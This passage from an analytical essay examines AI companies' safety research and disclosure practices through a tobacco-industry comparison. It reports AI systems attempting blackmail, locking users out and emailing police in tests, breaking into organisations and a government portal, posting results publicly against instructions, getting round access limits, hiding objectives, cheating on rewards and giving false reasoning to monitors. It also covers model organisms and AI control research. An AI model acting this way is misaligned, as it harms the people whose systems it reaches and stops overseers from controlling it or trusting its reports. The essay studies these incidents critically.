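IAPS, where the three worked, still has a summary online, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, that gives the total as 61 papers. The corrected total is 80, because a fault in their code had excluded relevant papers.

The second version also had gaps. In *IAPS*, a forum post about the study, Stein-Perlman (2024) called counting papers crude because it ignores their quality. In the comments, Arthur Conmy, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, said that the data missed about half of his company's interpretability work and mislabelled two papers. Oscar Delaney replied that the two labels came from a language model's first pass, which the team had since corrected by hand. He agreed that the missing papers were a real limitation, and said that their titles lacked the search terms and the company's website didn't link to them. He declined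 to add them because fixing only one company's list would have made the comparison less fair.

These omissions affect Anthropic's share of the interpretability papers. Delaney and colleagues credit Anthropic with 12 of them (they give the total as 19 in one place and 17 in another) and suggest that the topic's popularity may reflect that company's values and history more than commercial incentives in general. A strict selection view would have trouble explaining this, since customers see little of the benefit. Taking the total as 19, Anthropic's share is 63%. Conmy listed three missing papers, two blog posts that he thought comparable to Anthropic items in the count, and two more papers that a looser definition would admit. Adding the three papers lowers Anthropic's share to 55%, and adding all seven items lowers it to 46%. Adding all seven would also raise interpretability from 24% to about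 30% of all the research counted.

So the founders' values probably explain less of the interest in interpretability than the published figures suggest, and the topic is a bigger exception to the selection view. Anthropic still did far more than its share of the research. Its motives are hard to separate, because work the founders believe in also helps the company hire researchers who have a choice of employers.

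Scientific results also affect how many papers developers publish on a topic. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published disappointing results for sparse autoencoders, a technique for splitting a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts, and announced that it was giving the technique lower priority. Someone counting papers afterwards might have mistaken this change for a loss of commercial interest.

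### How the 2024 forecast turned out

Delaney and colleagues used their ratings to predict that companies would continue to neglect three topics: deliberately misaligned models, interactions among many AI systems, and safety by design.

Researchers call a deliberately misaligned model a *model organism*, after the mice and flies that biologists study when they can't experiment on people. For example, they might train a model to deceive its users, then test whether ordinary safety training removes the deception. Anthropic's researchers pioneered the method and found that the deception generally persisted. Delaney and colleagues thought that companies would mostly avoid such work because it doesn't help sell anything, might frighten the public and could help someone prove in court that the company knew its products might be unsafe. In 1966, a lawyer for American Tobacco gave much the same reason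 for not painting tar on mice.

AI companies went ahead with research into the hazards of their own products. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists a selection of what each large developer published that year. Anthropic's entries include a study that tested lie-detection methods on a varied set of dishonest models. OpenAI's include work on *emergent misalignment*, the finding that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general. The forecast had allowed for Anthropic to continue such research, but not OpenAI.

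The forecast was too gloomy, possibly for several reasons. A model that researchers have deliberately spoiled is not on sale, so publishing its faults admits less than publishing a fault in ChatGPT would. Emergent misalignment may also matter to buyers, because a business could cause it by accident when retraining a model on its own carelessly prepared data. The hazard had also become easier to find. Claude's blackmail attempt, for example, came from an ordinary model in a contrived situation. This is the clearest case in the record of AI developers publishing work that a cautious cigarette company's lawyer would have stopped.

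The forecast did better on the other two topics. Arb Research's selection for the three companies includes little work on interactions among many AI systems or on safety by design. Its compilers spent only about two hours on each entry, so they may have missed some work.

Research on interactions between AI agents was never as neglected as the search suggested. Google DeepMind had a team working on games between many agents and had published Melting Pot, a set of tests for cooperation, which the search missed partly because its title contains no safety terms. The topic has also become more pressing for the companies. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering inside the company at any time. In the same week OpenAI disclosed six incidents, in at least one of which its models had communicated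 between environments that the company meant to keep apart. If more papers on the subject appear now, it will look as though companies fund research on a hazard after it embarrasses them, as the selection view expects.

The British government has funded safety by design, putting £59 million into a programme to build AI systems with mathematical guarantees. Companies whose products all depend on current methods have an obvious reason to leave this research to others, but they may also doubt that it will work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that long championed a related theoretical approach, moved away from it because it had grown pessimistic about getting results in time. Companies' neglect of the topic is poor evidence of commercial bias when its own enthusiasts neglect it too.

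Delaney and colleagues also expected companies to do somewhat more on four other topics, including *control*, which means limiting the damage a model can do even if it is working against its developer. One commenter on Stein-Perlman's post asked why they hadn't listed control as neglected, since they had found no papers on it and few incentives to write any. Delaney and colleagues had already explained in the study that they saw no conflict between control and companies' interests, and thought companies would take it up if outsiders first showed that it was promising. By 2025, according to Arb Research, Anthropic had a control team and Google DeepMind had a group whose work included control. This is encouraging for charities because it suggests that outside money can start research that companies later pay for, at least when the research doesn't make their products worse.

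### What companies study after release

Judging whether 39% of papers on human feedback is a lot requires a comparison, which Strauss and colleagues provide. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and so on) from January 2020 to March 2025, written at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI or at six American universities. Using keyword searches and an AI model, they identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. They divided credit for joint work, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counts as half a paper for OpenAI.

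Strauss and colleagues then searched all the papers for eight subjects that matter once people are using a product, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. About 4% of company papers touched on any of them, compared with 6% of university papers. They conclude that companies "severely neglect" these risks, and that business incentives increasingly shape what companies study.

The gap is too small to support much of that argument. It comes from 67 of about 1,527 company papers and 217 of about 3,578 university papers. At the universities' rate, the five companies would have published about 93 such papers, or 26 more in five years. That difference is probably not due to chance, but dividing the papers by subject changes how to interpret it. The rates below come from the counts that Strauss and colleagues report.

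| Subject | University papers per 1,000 | Company papers per 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine | 14.8 | 5.9 |
| Misinformation | 14.8 | 5.2 |
| Finance | 10.1 | 5.9 |
| Invented facts and coding errors | 7.8 | 15.7 |
| Flattery, persuasion and similar behaviour | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Advertising and hiring | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Copyright | 0.8 | 1.3 |

Most companies don't have the medical and business schools that universities do. Without medicine and finance, the totals are nearly equal, at roughly 3.7% for universities and 3.4% for companies. The medicine and finance rows are also a poor measure of hazard research. Strauss and colleagues classed only 26% of the medical papers and 18% of the finance papers as safety research, so a paper on using a model to read company accounts could count as work on a high-stakes risk.

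The rest of the table fits the selection view better than the headline figure does. Companies wrote about invented facts and coding errors, which annoy customers, at twice the universities' rate. They wrote about misinformation, which mostly harms people other than the customer, at about a third of the universities' rate. The misinformation comparison rests on only eight company papers and would change if the search missed a few, but both differences are in the direction the selection view predicts.

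The two rates are close for flattery and persuasion, which is unexpected if the tobacco parallel holds. None of the papers in this group, whether from companies or universities, covered addiction or emotional attachment to chatbots, but the gap should be read differently for each group. University researchers lack access to millions of private conversations, whereas companies have that access and would find in the conversations the evidence a plaintiff wants. Companies may have studied the question without publishing.

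Universities are also an imperfect baseline, because many of their AI professors have taken money from large technology companies, as Abdalla and Abdalla found. If that money steers academic work towards the subjects companies study, comparing academic and company research will understate commercial influence.

Strauss and colleagues blame both commerce and worry about human extinction, which they call an ideology. They think this worry has drawn companies towards studying the model in the laboratory and away from studying the product in use. Delaney and colleagues make nearly the opposite complaint, fearing that companies will neglect hazards that only more advanced systems would pose. Both complaints can be fair, since studying either group of hazards brings in little revenue. But if sincere worry about catastrophe also influences what companies study, commercial motives don't fully explain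 their choices.

By one measure, safety and reliability made up a larger share of the companies' papers (16%) than of the universities' (12%). But the definition covers making a system helpful and functional as well as harmless, so much of what improves a chatbot for its customers counts as safety. Ren and colleagues met the same difficulty when they found that scores on many safety tests rise with general capability.

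Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, tracked the safety share of developers' published research over time, using an AI model to sort the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers. OpenAI's share was rising and Anthropic's was falling steadily, the reverse of their reputations. But readers of Finke's repost of the article pointed out that he had not searched a separate website where Anthropic puts much of its alignment work. Another reader objected that developers rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable, so counting publications cannot show what fraction of their work is on safety.

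### Staff and computing power

Staff and spending figures avoid some of these problems, but few exist and most come from outsiders. When the large developers refused to give a Mint columnist their staff numbers, the columnist asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to estimate them from LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. The resulting opinion column, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* (March 2026), reports that the firm found 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4%. Anthropic had 119 of the 373.

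Glass.ai counted generously, including fellows on temporary contracts and people with vague job titles, though a search of public profiles will miss staff who don't advertise what they do. Three of the companies said the estimates were too low but gave no figures of their own. Anthropic said that safety was part of the work of all its key teams, which may well be true but can't be checked. Arb Research's independent estimates are similar, with safety teams ranging from under 1% to under 5% of staff at five large developers.

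Who counts as safety staff matters more than the precision of either estimate. Arb Research guesses that more than 500 people across the industry work on what it calls iterative alignment, which means adjusting models by training on their outputs, as in RLHF. That group alone may be larger than Glass.ai's total for four companies. Arb guesses that only 10 to 50 people, some of them at universities and nonprofits, work on unlearning, which would remove dangerous knowledge that few customers would miss. These numbers are rough, but the ratio is at least ten to one, so even with considerable error, more people would be doing the work that customers reward.

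The only recent figure from a developer is for computing power. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, includes a measure of how the company divides its computing between kinds of work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety took about 6% of the computing that Anthropic used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, and that research led by AI took about 12%. Scripps News instead says that between 6% and 12% went to safety monitoring, but it seems to have combined the two figures, so 6% is the more cautious reading.

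Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on computing for research and development in 2025. If 6% of that had gone to safety, it would have come to about $250 million. Nobody has reported the actual share for 2025, though, and the 6% figure covers a single week in July, which is too short a period to give a reliable yearly figure. Computing power is also a poor measure of some kinds of safety research. Training a large model takes enormous amounts of it, while a researcher can spend months studying the inside of a small one, so safety's share of the staff could be larger than its 6% share of the computing.

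Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and check measurements like this one. If the evaluators also broke down the 6% by hazard, outsiders could see how much of it went to prompt injections, which worry customers, and how much to biological weapons, which mostly don't worry them.

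## Which findings AI developers publish, delay or withhold

Evaluators working inside a company could also see how much of its safety research is never released. Everyone else has to judge from what developers publish, what their staff say and what lawsuits reveal. That evidence is incomplete, but it suggests that developers withhold methods and findings for different reasons. Rivals can copy a method, while a finding is mostly useful to customers, regulators and people with a grievance.

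### Why a useful repair is worth keeping secret

In the payoff model, a company loses 10 if it publishes a repair along with the finding, because rivals can copy the repair. That loss would disappear if no customer cared about the repair. So the usefulness that makes a developer willing to pay for research also makes it reluctant to share the result.

*On closed-door AI safety research*, a forum post from 2025, calls withholding safety research "safety hoarding". One example is a technique that reliably stops a model from cheating on its tests. Anthropic used an improvement of this kind to advertise its Claude 4 models, and a rival that knew the method could soon have advertised the same improvement. The post suggests that a developer might also want to be known as the only safe one, or might save a method until new regulations make it more valuable. A developer might even hide a method that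 is too expensive to use, so that critics don't ask why it isn't using it.

This last motive resembles that of Liggett's lawyers. In many American states, people who sue over a product's design have to show that the maker could reasonably have designed it differently. A developer that publishes a working fix but leaves it out of its product helps them show this, as Liggett would have done by selling its palladium cigarette.

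Developers also have a reason to share safety methods. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic told investors in October 2026 that a serious incident involving any company's advanced AI could damage its own business. Suppose a rival has a 5% chance of an accident that would cause Anthropic a loss of 100, and Anthropic's method would cut that chance to 1%. Sharing the method would then reduce Anthropic's expected loss by 4, less than the 10 it loses by publishing in the payoff model. Anthropic would gain from sharing only if its loss from the accident were more than 250.

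One reader of the post objected, much as people who hold the selection view would, that customers reward only ordinary kinds of safety. Everyone would benefit from a lower risk of human extinction, whichever company they bought from. If so, a developer gains no selling point by withholding a method that prevents only catastrophes, and would probably withhold mostly methods that also prevent everyday failures. Some of those failures matter a great deal. For example, a model that quietly takes extra computing power for its own purposes wastes a customer's money, and its behavior is also an early sign of something worse.

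Companies may keep safety research private when it also makes their products more valuable. Self-driving cars are an extreme case, because nobody can sell a driverless car that crashes too often. The post describes a 2025 study in which Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed people in that industry about crash data. The interviewees regarded safety knowledge as private because it gave their companies a competitive edge, and one said that "the data is the new gold".

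### What developers have done with their methods

OpenAI published InstructGPT's training method in detail in 2022, when it was already selling the models, and Anthropic published constitutional AI that December, a few months before Claude went on sale. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, after ChatGPT's success, it gave no details of the training method in its technical report, citing both competition and safety. This sequence fits the idea that companies grew more secretive once they saw what their methods were worth. But OpenAI also withheld the model's size and training data, so the secrecy wasn't aimed specifically at safety methods.

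Google DeepMind later tightened its publication rules, according to a Financial Times report of April 2025 summarised in the forum post. The company had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and now required researchers to convince several members of staff before publishing. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become especially wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse or less safe than competitors' models. The rules could therefore hold back both useful methods and unfavourable findings. Google DeepMind still published some safety work, including a paper that month of more than 100 pages on its approach to the safety of very advanced AI.

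The post also collected accounts from staff. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work went unpublished and that it "really should do more to get it out there". Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, said that the company published most of its research relevant to human extinction, but that he might be unusually good at ignoring pushback. Steven Adler, another former employee, said he had met such pushback on several projects. These accounts are compatible because French-Owen was describing mostly practical work, such as preventing abuse and prompt injection, which also has the most commercial value.

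A prominent Anthropic employee told the post's writer in late 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even when this hurt it commercially, though it did not publish everything. Another said more recently that researchers were "generally very free to publish things". Both were still employees and their statements were unsworn, but nobody in the post contradicts them.

Much of this work probably goes unpublished for mundane reasons. Writing a paper takes weeks that a team could spend on the next model, and a series of small engineering improvements doesn't make a paper. Some methods would help attackers, and some researchers worry that models trained on papers about misbehaving AI will learn to misbehave. According to the post, reasons like these probably account for most of what stays private. But whatever the reason for withholding a method, a rival's product is just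 as unsafe without it. People who hold the acceleration view would mind this secrecy less, because a useful method that stays inside one company speeds up only that company.

Developers can also share research with one another without publishing it. In March 2025 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed an agreement, drafted by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and new capabilities. As far as the public can tell, the agreement doesn't commit them to share fixes, and it is unclear how binding it is. Private channels between competitors can do good or harm. Cigarette makers, for example, used the Tobacco Institute and a joint legal defence partly to keep one another quiet.

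### Findings that companies published

The next table gives dates for five findings. The last is about social media, where an AI developer has also been accused of suppressing what it learned.

| Finding | When the company learned of it | When others did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude tried blackmail in a test | Before the model's launch | May 2025, from Anthropic's launch report |
| Claude models broke into three organisations during tests | Unclear, but the tests went back to April 2026 | 30 July 2026, from Anthropic |
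| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | 20 July 2026, a week after the attack | 16 July, from Hugging Face, which did not yet know who was responsible; OpenAI's full report on 26 August |
| An OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian government portal | August 2026 | The government heard on 10 September 2026 |
| People who stopped using Facebook felt better | 2020, according to court filings | November 2025, from the filings |

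Nobody outside Anthropic could have forced it to publish the blackmail result. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the launch report for its Claude 4 models, was the company's first to include a detailed alignment assessment. It also described test scenarios in which users engaged in serious wrongdoing and the instructions told Claude to take initiative. In these tests, Claude sometimes locked the users out of their systems or emailed journalists and the police.

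Much of the press coverage was hostile. Some readers of the forum post thought the press had punished Anthropic for being the only company to publish such findings. Another thought Anthropic's marketing had made the behaviour sound intended, although the report called it concerning. The coverage doesn't seem to have hurt sales much. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* puts the company's revenue at $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, more than three times the pace it had expected to reach by the end of 2025. Sales might have grown faster without the bad press, but this disclosure can't have been very expensive.

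Anthropic has also let outsiders check its work. In its *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic (2025) assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4, launched that May, would cause a catastrophe by working against the company. It published the report with a review by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and said that its own policy did not yet depend on the result. Some of the text is redacted, and readers can't tell whether the redactions hide information that would help attackers or information that would embarrass the company. This is one reason to involve a reviewer who can see more than the public.

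Developers made their 2026 disclosures under more pressure. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked, and four days later OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents. By then Hugging Face, other security experts and probably the police had reason to look for the attacker, so OpenAI's admission of responsibility is weak evidence of its candour. Its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* of 26 August is better evidence, because OpenAI allowed METR to investigate and publish its own account on the same day. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, a finding unflattering to OpenAI.

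Anthropic announced its three breaches on 30 July, ten days after OpenAI identified its agents as the source of the Hugging Face attack. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* reports that the company blamed tests it had set up wrongly. The timing suggests that the Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to check its own records, or at least made staying silent look riskier. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares, and had submitted a confidential draft of the necessary filing to the American stock market regulator on 1 June (Anthropic, 2026). A company in that position has a strong reason to disclose a break-in before investors buy.

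Both companies have since published reports of smaller incidents. *OpenAI και Anthropic έφτιαξαν μοντέλα AI που τρέμουν να βγάλουν στην αγορά* (2026), in the Greek newspaper Ta Nea, describes an OpenAI report of 20 July about an internal model that posted its results publicly on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, despite instructions to use the company's private chat. In October Anthropic reported that its models had exploited software weaknesses, submitted real forms on websites and got round limits on their access to data. It said the incidents did little damage and involved no customer data. These reports are fairly good evidence of openness, since most of the incidents were too small for anyone else to have noticed.

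Reports that Claude broke into somebody's system by itself also differ from the usual disclosure. Strauss and colleagues observed in 2025 that when AI companies reported risks at all, they wrote almost entirely about malicious users and ignored harm from ordinary commercial use. When Anthropic reports that a hacker misused Claude, it can present itself as the company that caught him, but it cannot take that credit when Claude acts by itself.

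### Findings that came out late, or through other people

OpenAI learned in August 2026 that one of its agents had gained access to an Australian government portal, and told the government on 10 September, between 10 and 40 days later. Working out what an agent did takes time, and OpenAI was dealing with several incidents at once, but the owner of a system needs an early warning more than a complete account. For comparison, European privacy law gives a company 72 hours to tell the regulator about a breach of personal data it holds, and lets it send the details later.

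The accusation against Meta is more like the tobacco cases. In November 2025 Reuters reported on court filings by American school districts that are suing Meta and other social media companies. The districts allege that in 2020 Meta worked with the survey company Nielsen on a study in which people stopped using Facebook and Instagram. They say that people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and that Meta then called off further work. They also say that staff privately told a senior executive the result was valid, and that one employee worried that keeping quiet would look like what the tobacco companies did.

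Meta replied that it had stopped the study because the method was flawed, and that it had worked for years to make its products safer for teenagers. Its objection to the method may be reasonable, since people in such a study know they have given up Facebook and may report feeling better because they expect to. Lawyers also chose the quotations to win a case. But Meta could have run a better study, and according to the filings it dropped the question instead.

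A month later, WIRED's sources complained that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on the harm AI might do to the economy. Tom Cunningham, an economist who left the company, told colleagues that the economic research team was under pressure to act as OpenAI's advocate. OpenAI answered that the team does rigorous analysis, and its chief strategy officer told staff that the company should build solutions to hard problems as well as publish research about them. In the forum post, a former OpenAI policy researcher similarly said that it was "much harder" to publish a problem without a solution. The two accounts may come from overlapping groups of people, but they describe the same rule, which would stop a good deal of hazard research. Cigarette makers that followed it would have published almost nothing about the hazards of smoking, because they could fix so few of them.

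OpenAI has published some uncomfortable findings about its users. In October 2025, *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs that they may be planning suicide. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is more than a million people. The figure doesn't show whether ChatGPT made any of them worse. OpenAI released it after a family had sued over a teenager's death, and together with a model that it said handled such conversations much better. Still, no cigarette company volunteered a comparable number about its customers in the 1960s.

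Developers seem more willing to publish how a model behaved in a test than how a product affects its users. This makes the industry harder to defend, because research on users is the closest equivalent to tobacco companies' research on smokers.

### Whether AI developers face an admission problem

Cigarette makers feared that any admission of harm would count against everything they had ever sold. AI developers seem much more willing to disclose their products' faults. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, for example, it told customers how often an older model had exceeded its permissions.

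Part of the explanation is how quickly models go out of date. OpenAI released a successor to Astra less than three months after launching it. A developer that criticises last year's model loses few sales, and the criticism helps to sell this year's. A model that is on sale for only eight months also has fewer possible victims than cigarettes, which companies sold for decades before admitting any harm. The American government estimates that smoking kills about 480,000 people a year in the United States.

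But AI products reach many people quickly. If one in a million of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in April 2025 had come to serious harm, 500 people or families would have had a reason to sue, even if OpenAI had then withdrawn the model. Withdrawing it might even make their cases harder to prove, because subscribers can test a chatbot while it is on sale, but only the developer can run it after it is retired. The developer's own test results may then be the best evidence left, which gives it Wagner's reason for not running the tests in the first place.

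Some faults, such as ChatGPT's flattery, persist from one model to the next. In 2025 OpenAI blamed the flattery on one update. If it had said instead that training on people's approval tends to produce flattery, the admission would have covered almost every version of ChatGPT. Nothing suggests that lawyers chose the narrower explanation, and the update was what OpenAI's engineers had just changed. But developers have more to lose by admitting a fault that all their products share, so an admission problem is most likely to appear with such faults.

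Anthropic's blackmail result is a partial counterexample because the fault was not confined to one model or company. A cigarette maker that made a similar admission about cancer would have brought lawsuits against the whole industry. When Anthropic published, nobody was known to have lost money to a blackmailing assistant. Admitting a hazard is much easier before it has hurt anyone, and developers who publish early are probably acting in their own interest as well as the public's.

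### What Anthropic told investors

Securities law reduces the usual benefits of staying silent about risks. Before a company first sells shares to the American public, it has to file a document called an S-1. If the S-1 leaves out an important fact, investors who lose money can sue, usually without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them, while listing another risk has almost no downside for the company.

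Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October 2026. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, risks take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, or about 28%. SpaceX, which also develops AI, had devoted 38 of more than 250 pages to risks in its own filing. An expert on share offerings told CBS News that long lists of risks are common, so little can be concluded from the length, but some of the contents are unusual. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

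Anthropic said that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline as a result". This is as if Reynolds had told shareholders that its machines for measuring tar were becoming unreliable. Anthropic also said that its models do a growing share of its safety research, and that a misaligned one could undermine that work. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* adds that the company described its decisions to release models as judgement calls that it cannot guarantee to get right.

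This is more than any cigarette maker told investors while it was denying that smoking causes cancer. The big American cigarette companies had shareholders too, but securities law did not make them admit the danger. The law punishes a company for leaving out what it knows, so a company that has never looked for a hazard escapes punishment unless somebody also penalises it for not looking. A list of risks also describes what might happen in general terms, and investors don't receive the test results behind it. The incidents that NDTV Profit and Hindustan Times picked out of the S-1, a hacking campaign in 2025 and the recent cybersecurity failures, were already public.

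Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company told investors too little. He complains that it mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated most alignment problems as ordinary ones, and played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. If he is right about the last point, Anthropic emphasised safety less to shareholders, who bear its cost, than it does to business customers. But his reading is hard to reconcile with the fact that most reporters found the filing alarming. Both reactions are understandable, since a warning can be unusually strong for a share offering and still be weaker than what the company's founders say elsewhere.

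### The staff warnings of November 2026

On 24 November 2026, a few weeks after the S-1, the news site Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful models. It cited more than two dozen people who knew of the internal discussions. Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026), a Spanish-language account of the report, lists two main worries. The first is that models trained with rewards get better at cheating as they become more capable, even if that means getting past safety barriers. The second is that the most advanced models show less of their reasoning and sometimes give false reasoning that satisfies the people monitoring them. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* adds that, according to the sources,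 the systems had become difficult and at times impossible to control in tests.

In March 2025, OpenAI had already published a small example of this kind of problem, in which training taught a model to hide its cheating. The report added some insiders' views on how serious the problem had become and what to do about it. Some expected a technical solution, some wanted to keep future models for internal use, and others wanted their companies to stop training new ones. Some also feared that executives would put profit before safety, and IBTimes UK notes that the report included no response from executives to that charge.

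The companies did answer the rest. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it may slow down or hold models back even if that puts it at a disadvantage. According to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, Anthropic had delayed an early stage of training a recent model to strengthen security. OpenAI said that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Six days before the report, it had said publicly that it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour during training, and it gave the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it had held back.

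Outsiders can't settle who is right because, as Inc. Russia points out, the companies keep the details of these models private, and nobody independent can judge how large the dangers are. Axios's sources were anonymous, and frightened people are more likely to talk to a reporter. But there were more than two dozen of them, and their account agrees with the S-1 that models conceal things. Anthropic told investors that its ability to measure alignment "may decline", while the sources described control that had already failed in some tests. That difference could matter in court. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Google's parent company for describing a security problem as a possibility after it had already happened. Anthropic is better protected, because it did tell investors that its models were already concealing things.

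Anthropic's shares fell below their offering price for the first time on the morning of the report, according to IBTimes UK. The fall may have had other causes, but investors who lost money have a new reason to compare the S-1 with what the staff knew. Congress may want to do the same; Representative Greg Casar said Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees.

Keeping models for internal use would also affect what developers publish. They issue their long reports of test results when they launch a model, so a model that never launches may never get a report. OpenAI described the faults of GPT-6.1 Astra when it shelved the model, but it had already planned a launch and had to explain the change. A company that builds a dangerous model and never plans to sell it doesn't have to explain anything to customers.

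### How long a buried finding can stay buried

The lack of a scandal as bad as tobacco's is only weak evidence that AI developers have nothing comparable in their files, because buried findings can take decades to come out. Much of what is known about the cigarette makers' research comes from files that leaked or that courts opened in the 1990s, some thirty years after the meetings and experiments they describe. If OpenAI had buried a finding when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and the finding had a 5% chance of coming out each year, there would have been an 81% chance that it was still secret in November 2026. Even at 20% a year, the chance would have been about 41%.

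AI companies' secrets probably come out faster than tobacco companies' did, because AI staff change jobs often and talk to reporters, and outsiders can test chatbots. Meta's study took about five years to reach the public. Outside testing can find faults that show up in a model's answers, but only the developer can study how millions of private conversations affect people over several years. If it stops such a study early, there may be no finding to leak.
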